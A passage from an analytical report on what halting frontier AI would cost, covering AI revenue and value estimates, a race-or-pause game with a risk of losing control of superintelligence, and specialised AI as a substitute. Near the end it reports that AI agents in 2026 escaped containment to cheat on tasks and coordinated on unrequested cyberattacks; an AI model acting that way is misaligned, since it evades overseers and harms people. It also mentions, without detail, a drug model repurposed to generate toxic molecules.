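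A substitute also lowers the cost to donors. Take again a technology worth 100 a year, with a substitute worth 95 and a transition cost of 30. Compensating a country in full for ten years would cost 80, and a single grant of 30 might be enough, since the country also avoids some harm. With no substitute, full compensation would cost 1,000 over the same period, and the country would expect another 100 every year after that. Yasuní was closer to the case with no substitute. Ecuador planned to invest the money in renewable energy and other projects, but these would have replaced the lost income only gradually, if at all.

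Ecuador was also asking to be paid for income it had never received. Donors could judge the size of that income only from Ecuador's forecast, and if the plan had succeeded, they would have had nothing new to inspect because the forest would have stayed as it was. The Multilateral Fund mostly avoids paying countries for benefits they have not yet had. A country with no refrigerator factory can get help training technicians and controlling imports, but no compensation for the factory it might have built.

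Donors may have to pay for a second switch if the first substitute is also harmful. In the 1990s the Multilateral Fund helped factories move from CFCs to HCFCs, and it has since paid some of the same factories to stop using HCFCs. Other factories have moved to HFCs, which the Fund is now helping countries give up too.

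## What frontier AI is worth, and to whom

Before anyone could compensate a country for accepting limits on frontier AI, the two sides would have to agree on what the country was giving up. Published figures for AI's value range from tens of billions of dollars a year to more than the present world economy, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
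|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year for OpenAI, $68 billion for Anthropic | What customers pay |
| Investors' expectations | About $2.2 trillion for Anthropic alone | A guess at all the company's future profits |
| Consumer gain | $183 billion a year in the United States | What users would want in return for giving up AI tools |
| Productivity | Up 2.1 percent in a year in the United States | Output per hour of work, whatever the cause |
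| Growth forecasts | From under 0.1 percent a year extra to total growth of more than 30 percent | What a model predicts from its assumptions |

### Sales and share prices

OpenAI's annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). They had hardly changed in two months and were about 20 percent below the company's target. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

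The two figures are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method produced $70 billion, compared with $50 billion under OpenAI's own method.

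Neither company makes a profit. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Investors still valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). By early December the shares had risen 45 percent, which puts the company at roughly $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its yearly sales. At ten times sales, which would be a high price for a company that had stopped growing, Anthropic would be worth $680 billion. The remaining $1.5 trillion reflects investors' expectation that it will grow.

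### What users gain

Most people pay little or nothing for AI tools, so sales understate the tools' value to users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, they calculated that in March 2026 the average user would have wanted $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. With 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that a July survey raised the total to $183 billion.

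Users' valuations varied widely. Half would have accepted about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, the highest value the method allows, those who refused account for $60 of the $124.50 average. About one user in eight therefore receives nearly half of the measured benefit, and probably more than half of the true benefit.

The respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they had chosen to take online surveys and may use AI more than most people. The question was also about losing every AI tool at once, which even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would not require.

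### From faster coding to finished software

Saving time on one task does not always lead to more of what customers want. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI sped up the work without making it sloppier. But developers told to double their output can also split their work into smaller changes, and the number of proposed changes does not measure whether anyone benefited from them.

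In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Some of the extra code may have improved the software without producing more releases, but most of the gain was lost before it could reach users.

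National statistics are even further removed from individual tasks. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The official release did not detail the causes, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes. Economists who disagree about AI are often arguing over small differences in these numbers. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon on whether American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s.

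### The assumption behind the growth forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known cautious estimates of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and that using it would be profitable for about 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that 4.6 percent by an average of 14 percent, productivity rises by a total of about 0.66 percent over the decade. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

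At the other extreme, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate a roughly even chance that, this century, widespread automation will be followed by growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. Ordinarily, a company can buy more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If an AI system can do a worker's job, the company can buy more of those systems too, and their output can pay for still more.

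In one model, the result depends on how much it costs to build an AI system that does the work of one person. The model puts this cost at $15,000, based on the price of computer hardware and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, an economy that invested 20 percent of its income, a share Western countries have often saved, could grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the cost were $30,000, the economy would have to invest about 32 percent of its income to reach 30 percent growth.

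These forecasts differ in whether they assume AI can replace people in nearly all tasks or only in some. Suppose a job has two steps that take equal time. If AI makes the first step instant, each worker produces twice as much, but further improvements in AI don't help because a person still has to do the second step. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that resist automation limit total output. If AI can do both steps, output can grow as fast as companies can build computers. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent already looks too low for programming, where AI agents now do much of the work, but rapid progress in programming is only weak evidence about how much of the work of plumbers and nurses AI can do.

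Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth. They doubt that such regulation would last, because it would need long-term global coordination while the cost of training AI kept falling.

### What the next models would add

None of these totals isolates the extra value of the models that a halt would prevent. Sales can grow because models improve or because more people use existing models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls these progress and diffusion. It estimates that the combined annualized sales of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and predicts that sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. If the two companies pass $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, the paper still predicts that AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar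 industry.

The consumer surveys allow a rough estimate of how much value came from better models. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month. For the 99 million Americans who were already users in July 2025, that rise was worth about $31 billion a year, compared with a total of $172 billion. The part due to better models may be smaller, because some of the rise probably came from people learning to use the tools. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, although companies released new models in those months too, and the total grew only because there were more users.

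Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference in value between people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which suggests a typical user would lose little by moving to a slightly weaker model. Business customers may be more demanding. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges based on how much data its models process, with less from subscriptions. A survey of individuals captures little of what companies gain.

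Individual releases have had very different effects. You and Bye think that AI coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized sales then more than tripled from $9 billion in three months, an increase of at least $18 billion a year. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in the autumn of 2026, its customers did not increase their spending. Two releases are too few to average, but they suggest that the value of AI progress jumps when a model becomes good enough for a new kind of work. That makes it hard to forecast the benefits that any particular halt would forgo.

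A company's sales are also a poor guide to what its next model is worth to everyone else. If a new model takes $10 billion in sales from a rival whose product is nearly as good, its developer gains $10 billion but customers gain very little. Some of OpenAI's difficulty came from this kind of competition, because Google's latest model was winning customers at the same time. A halt that applied to every developer would remove the need to keep up, so each company would lose less than if it stopped alone.

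In the explosive-growth models, nearly all of AI's value comes from systems that do not exist yet. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, while one growing at 3 percent takes more than 23. If such growth is possible, a long halt would forgo far more than all of AI's present benefits combined. But the growth would come from systems able to do nearly any human job, which are also the systems that supporters of a halt fear most. It would be hard to write a rule that prevented the danger and kept the growth.

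### Who would lose

A halt that applied to all AI developers might not hurt them much at first. They could keep selling their existing models, spend less on training, and stop worrying that a competitor would release something better. Similarly, most German electricity producers made more money after the nuclear closures because the closures limited supply.

Developers have already committed to growth. Anthropic has agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, yet its sales in the first nine months of 2026 were $33.2 billion. It could use the computers to serve customers instead of training new models, but only if demand for its existing models grew enough. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion in reserve, which would last about three years at that pace. Companies in this position depend on investors'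 confidence in their next model.

Shareholders and chip makers would probably be the first to lose from an international halt, because share prices adjust as soon as expectations change. On 4 December 2026, when news broke that OpenAI's sales had stalled, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, fell 8 percent, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI's sales explain only part of Nvidia's fall. A halt would be much worse news for investors than one company's flat quarter.

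Most users would lose little in the first years of a restriction. The heaviest users are the most likely to object, especially programmers, who have gained the most from recent models. If developers keep only a small share of the total benefit, as with reactors and vaccines, users would still bear most of the eventual loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that innovators kept about 3 percent of the gains from major technologies in the second half of the twentieth century.

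Restricting frontier AI would cost governments tax revenue and possibly military power. The United States has the most company profits to lose, because the largest developers are American. A country without such companies would give up future access to better models, but it would not lose any current profits.

### Lobbying and local votes

The companies and their investors have the most concentrated stake, and they spend money to protect it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Neither group campaigns for a halt to AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic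 sell similar products, so a company's commercial stake does not determine which rules it will support. Some oil refiners similarly came to defend limits on lead in petrol.

Opposition has been strongest where people expect to bear the burdens of AI without gaining from it. On 3 November 2026, American voters voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town out of dozens voted in favour of data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also emphasises pollution.

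In Texas the argument was partly about the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, said rural voters had noticed that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. The state's newly elected senator, James Talarico, has called for ending the exemption.

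These votes are weak evidence that Americans would accept limits on AI itself. A town that turns away a data centre avoids the noise and the demand on its power supply, but its residents can still use the same chatbots, because the company will build somewhere else. They forgo a few jobs and some local tax revenue, much less than they would forgo under a national limit on new models. If enough towns refuse, though, they could slow the whole industry without anyone having decided to.

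### A game between two states

A government that stops developing frontier AI would give up money, and if its rival carries on, it may also lose military and diplomatic power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models this problem. Two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every kind of economically relevant work, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its superintelligence is safe if it wins.

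A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the advantage is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if it is 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3, for example from inventions that spread across borders. Losing control does the same harm, C, to both states, whichever of them caused it.

Take two equally capable states and a winner's advantage of 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, on the model's setting for low uncertainty about the technology. Its expected payoff is then

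0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

If losing control did no harm, a state's payoff from racing while its rival pauses would be 0.69, and racing would be the better choice. That payoff falls to 0.5 when the harm is about 1.6, and above that level each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival races, because the state's chance of winning falls to 18 percent and it still suffers from the rival's accidents. A state pauses alone only if the harm from losing control would exceed 8.9.

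The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for equal states:

| A state pauses if losing control costs more than | Winner's advantage 1 | Winner's advantage 0.7 | Winner's advantage 1, more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| When its rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

If the cost is below the top figure in each column, both states race. If it is above the bottom figure, both pause whatever the other does. Between the two figures, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable, because a state with less to fear from losing has less reason to cut corners. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favors a pause, since racing then brings a smaller advantage.

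Suppose the leader of two competing states would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and losing control reduces a state's payoff by 2. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The rival races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, an agreement broke down sooner when the leading country expected to win more, so theory does not settle which side would be harder to keep in a pause.

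A cost of 1.6 means that a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. That is a low bar, and anyone who takes losing control to mean human extinction would set the cost far higher. Governments that believed the 15 percent figure should therefore already want a joint pause. Either they think the danger is much smaller, or they don't trust each other to stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

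The model also leaves out the benefits that states forgo by waiting. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. If waiting lowered each state's payoff by 0.2, an invented figure, the expected payoff from a joint pause would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A joint pause would then be stable only if the loss from losing control were at least about 3.2, twice as much as before.

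### Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery

Britain once tried to keep its advantage over other countries by denying them a very productive technology. In the eighteenth century, an Indian hand spinner needed about 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine thread, according to Harold Catling's *The Spinning Mule* (1970). By about 1795, a worker with a power-assisted British machine needed 300 hours. Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen in 1774 and extended the ban to machines, models and plans in 1781. It had already outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers.

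People took the knowledge abroad anyway, mostly in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. A local merchant had bought American copies of such machines before Slater arrived, but nobody could get them to work properly. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and then helped to build a working power loom in Massachusetts in 1814.

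British cotton manufacturers wanted to keep textile machines from their foreign competitors, while the engineers who built the machines wanted to sell them abroad. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824, began licensing some machinery exports in 1825, and repealed the export ban in 1843. Chip makers today have a similar dispute with politicians who want to keep advanced AI chips from China.

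The ban may have slowed other countries a little. Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles in the mid-nineteenth century, but the ban was probably only a small part of the reason, because Britain also had cheap coal, experienced workers and a dense network of suppliers.

Britain's failure is good evidence that a restriction is hard to enforce when evading it is so profitable. It is weaker evidence about mutual restraint, because Britain kept using the machines itself. Other countries had not agreed to go without them and were getting nothing in return, and some American states offered rewards to anyone who could build them. In a mutual halt, each government would have a reason to enforce the limit at home if it believed the others were doing the same. It would also have to restrain its own most productive companies, which Britain never tried to do.

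## Specialised AI as a substitute for general models

Some people who want limits on frontier AI argue that we would give up little by adopting them, because systems confined to one domain could provide most of the benefits we hope to get from advanced AI. One system could design proteins for new medicines, another search for better battery materials, and a third forecast storms. None of them would need more general abilities, such as writing essays or running a company. If this is right, specialised AI could replace general models much as other refrigerants replaced CFCs.

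### The precedents in the MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) themselves make the comparison with CFCs in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose a single international laboratory with the sole right to train models using more than 10^24 operations, the threshold that Scher and colleagues later chose for their proposed halt. Everyone else could keep building narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud. The laboratory would also start with narrow scientific work, such as extending AlphaFold, and share the results with every member country.

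The proposal cites two precedents in which a restriction helped a safer alternative. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries moved from CFCs to HFCs. Limits on leaded petrol helped unleaded petrol, which Hausenloy and colleagues describe as initially less competitive but eventually better.

History partly supports the idea that restrictions encourage the development of substitutes. Patents on CFC substitutes rose steeply after the Montreal Protocol, and refiners invested in other ways to raise octane once they had to use less lead. But a new refrigerant only had to match CFCs, which were not improving, whereas general AI models improve every few months. A halt on new general models would give specialised developers time to catch up with the last permitted one, but the forgone benefit would still depend on what later general models could have done.

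Both precedents also had side effects that the proposal leaves out. HFCs later needed their own restriction, and the petrol additive MTBE contaminated groundwater. Hausenloy and colleagues are more cautious about another kind of substitute, general systems with safer designs, and concede that these could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power.

### A society of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for replacing large general models with many small expert ones, mainly to save energy and improve reasoning.

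Building an expert model starts with extracting a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, from textbooks and research papers. For example, one fact might be that a drug blocks a protein, and another that the protein is overactive in a disease. Software then follows chains of links to write questions with worked answers. In this example, the two links suggest that the drug might treat the disease. A small language model trains on thousands of these questions, and further training rewards it for both following the right chain and reaching the right answer.

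In the full design, a small general language model called an orchestrator splits each request into parts and sends them to the relevant specialised models. A question about diabetic kidney disease might go to separate models for diabetes, kidneys and drug safety. A final stage checks the combined answer against clinical guidelines or, in other fields, physical laws or formal proofs.

The evidence for specialised models as substitutes comes mostly from medicine. A model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) learned from about 24,000 medical questions that require combining facts, and then beat larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions in 15 areas of medicine. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, trained on questions that needed reasoning chains of up to three links. It outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general models of late 2025,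 on harder questions that needed four or five links. These results are good evidence that a small model can learn to combine facts in ways it has not seen before. They are weaker evidence about treating patients, because the test questions resemble the training questions, and newer general models might do better. A full society of specialised models working together is still a proposal.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, propose a simpler rule for the police. An organisation should prefer a narrow tool wherever it has the data, methods and expertise to build one, and should record its reasons when it uses a general model. They favour narrow tools because people can test them. A system that compares two faces has a measurable error rate, which testers can break down by sex or ethnicity, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether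 a summary of a witness statement is right. Relins and Birks expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable.

Relins and Birks also hold that a whole system counts as general if a general model performs any step in its process. By that standard, the society of experts would not be a narrow alternative, because its orchestrator is a general language model. A small orchestrator is far less capable than a frontier model, but Belova and colleagues expect the society to approach the breadth of a general intelligence as it gains experts, so making it a better substitute would also make it more like the systems that a halt is supposed to prevent.

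### Weather

Specialised AI has its clearest lead in weather forecasting, where a chatbot can explain a forecast but has to get it from a specialised system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to dozens of countries, put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025. It reported that the model beat its conventional physics simulation by up to 20 percent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

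AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and do not need a general AI model at any stage. They still rely on physics simulations, which helped reconstruct the historical record and supply the starting conditions for each day's forecast.

Specialised weather models also take little compute to train. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an influential early weather model, on 32 chips for about four weeks. Running at their full rated speed, the chips would have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the 10^24 limit. Halting frontier AI would therefore mean forgoing few benefits in weather forecasting.

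### Proteins

Until recently, protein design was also a task for specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would bind to five targets, a common first step towards a drug. A partner company made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

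GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper, according to the same article. Just over half of GPT-6.2's successes were against a single target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

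OpenAI's models did better on several computer tests.

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small binding proteins, tested in a laboratory | 10.9%, with specialised help | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7%, by an unreleased model | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
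| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory results come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. On the second task, only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. The specialised models are also not the newest, since RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and is now in its third version. NVIDIA's *Proteina Complexa* describes a newer specialised model that achieved success rates of up to 63.5 percent in a campaign against 133 targets, though that is the best result, not the average. OpenAI's models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the problem AlphaFold became famous for solving.

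Using specialised and general models together may work better than using either alone. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Anthropic's general models a 16,000-word guide, a computing budget and a list of targets. The models chose where on each target a protein should bind, installed open-source design tools, ran them and ranked the results. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements. Against one target, 28 of 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition on the same target.

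In that study, specialised models generated the proteins, and the general model did much of the expert work of running them. A laboratory under a halt would forgo only later improvements, since the design tools are open-source and existing general models would remain available. A laboratory that lost all access to general models could still design proteins but would need more specialists and more time.

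### Mathematics and coding

In mathematics, specialised systems led until about 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, reading the problems in English and finishing within the contest's time limit. General models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

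Small specialised provers can be efficient, but some depend on larger models. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses a large general model to break a theorem into smaller pieces and a specialised model with 7 billion parameters to prove them. Proof checkers such as Lean have a clear advantage over any model because they follow fixed rules. They are ordinary software, so a halt on frontier AI would not affect them.

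General models have overtaken specialised ones in programming too. In 2023 Microsoft's Phi-1, a small model trained on textbook-quality code, outperformed models a hundred times its size on coding tests, but that lead did not last. In early 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of o1-ioi, a model trained and equipped for programming contests, with o3, a later general model. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi finished around the middle of the field. Under the same limits, o3 scored high enough for a gold medal without any strategy written for contests.

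Commercial programming is even harder to confine to one domain. A programmer building a payroll system has to understand tax rules and interpret a customer's vague email, as well as know how to code.

### Why general models displace narrow ones

A general model can make a specialised one not worth building, even when the specialised one would do the job better. Suppose a hospital could build a specialised tool with benefits of 100, while a general model would bring benefits of 80. Collecting data and building the tool would cost 60, and writing instructions for the general model would cost 1. The hospital would gain 40 from the tool and 79 from the general model, so it would not build the tool. For a rarer job, the tool might bring benefits of only 50 and the general model 40, and the tool would not repay its cost of 60.

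Those numbers are invented, but Relins and Birks identify the same difference in cost. A narrow tool needs labelled data and specialist engineers, whereas each new use of a general model requires only a prompt. The general model's developer can also sell one product to hospitals, banks and schools, and spread the cost of training across all of them.

General models can also transfer what they have learned from one task to another. 凤凰网 reports that to design a protein for one of the targets, OpenAI's model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes that would support that interaction. This combined biology with programming and geometry in a way that a model trained only on protein structures could not.

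Using a general model may only postpone some of the work that a specialised one requires. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that chooses a general model over a specialised tool also skips the work of defining a correct answer, which may later lead to errors that nobody measures.

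Narrow models are most likely to keep their advantage where there is plenty of good data and people can check the answers. Weather forecasting has both, and each forecast can be checked within days. Narrow models also suit jobs that need a quick answer at low cost. Belova and colleagues cite a test in which a laptop running an 8-billion-parameter model answered a short prompt in 0.4 seconds, using about 3 joules, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in a third of a second.

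### Whether specialists need generalists

Many specialised language models begin as general ones. Belova and colleagues recommend starting from an existing general model and using a capable "teacher" model to help write the training material. OpenAI built a protein model, GPT-4b micro, from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, so specialised models like this may also benefit from being made larger.

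Despite this dependence, specialised AI would still have uses under a halt, because developers could keep using existing general models. New general models would have to stay under the cap of 10^24 training operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8 × 10^23 operations, just under the cap. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on the same text would exceed it, at about 1.9 × 10^24.

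A cap on training compute can also apply directly to a specialised model. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model. A treaty meant to leave specialised scientific models unrestricted would need an exemption for models like ESM3, and somebody would have to decide which models qualified.

### Narrow systems that are dangerous

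Exempting every narrow system would be a mistake, because some can be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company changed a drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making such a substance is a separate and difficult step. But the model was far from general and used much less computing power than any proposed limit.

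Restricting frontier models could still reduce this danger, because a general model can help people use specialised tools they would not otherwise understand. Shanehsazzadeh thinks any laboratory could run a protein campaign like the one with Claude. That would benefit medicine, but it would also give more people access to a technology that could be misused. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that another general model was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools. Removing a dangerous tool from the internet would achieve less if a general model could rebuild it.

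Specialised programming systems would also be hazardous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's general model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trained only on code might learn the same skill. A model built only to do AI research would be narrow, but it could speed up the development that a halt is meant to stop. An exemption for specialised systems would have to depend on what a system can do in its domain as well as on how many domains it covers.

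### The six properties

| Property | Specialised AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Performance | Ahead in weather, competitive in protein design, behind in mathematics and programming |
| Price | Often cheap to run, but each new use needs its own data and development |
| Readiness | Weather and protein models already in use; a society of experts still a proposal |
| Coverage | Good for some sciences, poor for programming, office work and rare tasks |
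| Own hazards | Low in weather, potentially severe in biology, hacking and AI research |
| Ownership | Many leading tools are free, and a few large companies own others |

The main weakness of specialised AI as a substitute is that it covers only some of the uses of general models. It looks like a much better substitute for the benefits people hope for, such as new medicines, than for what customers pay for now, much of which is programming. Even for medicines, a better design tool speeds up only one step, since a protein that binds its target still has to be shown to be safe and effective in patients.

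The claim that narrow systems could supply most of what people want is plausible for weather forecasting and parts of biology, but doubtful for AI as a whole. It was easier to defend in 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues were writing, because general models had not yet caught up with specialised ones in mathematics or begun to design proteins.

### Who would sell the substitute

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. A few AI companies already sell or develop specialised products. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, outperformed the company's general models up to GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* says that published prices apply from October 2026 and that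 only approved organisations can use the model.

GPT-Rosalind does not give OpenAI the incentive DuPont had to support restrictions. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from general models, and their investors are funding future ones. GPT-Rosalind also incorporates the abilities of GPT-5.5, so a halt would probably slow the improvement of future versions.

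Google's position is closer to DuPont's. Advertising provides most of its revenue, it has leading weather models, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs. It might lose less from a halt than its rivals would. But Google also competes at the frontier with Gemini, and nothing suggests that it expects specialised products to replace that business.

Nvidia develops specialised protein models, but it earns its money from chips, and it might sell fewer of them for training if developers built only small models. Many of the best protein tools are free, so a company would have to profit from the drugs it found with them or from services built around them. Drug companies could do this, but they would have little reason to lobby against general models, because those models also help their scientists.

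A halt that left existing general models on sale would further weaken the market for specialised AI, because most customers could keep the models they had. By contrast, once the ozone treaty ended CFC production, refrigerator manufacturers had to buy something else.

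## AI that advises but does not act

Specialised AI limits what a model knows. Some researchers would rather limit what it does. They want models that know as much as frontier models about medicine, law and engineering but only answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. They hope such advisers would keep most of AI's benefits without the dangers of systems that pursue goals. Those dangers became easier to see in 2026, when AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recounts in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

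### From tool AI to a closed gate

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. His example, which the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. In Karnofsky's account, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Because only the second step differs, he argued, programmers can make nearly any such system work as a tool. But anyone who can change that step can also turn a tool into an agent.

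In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected narrow tools to win commercially despite the advantages of agents.

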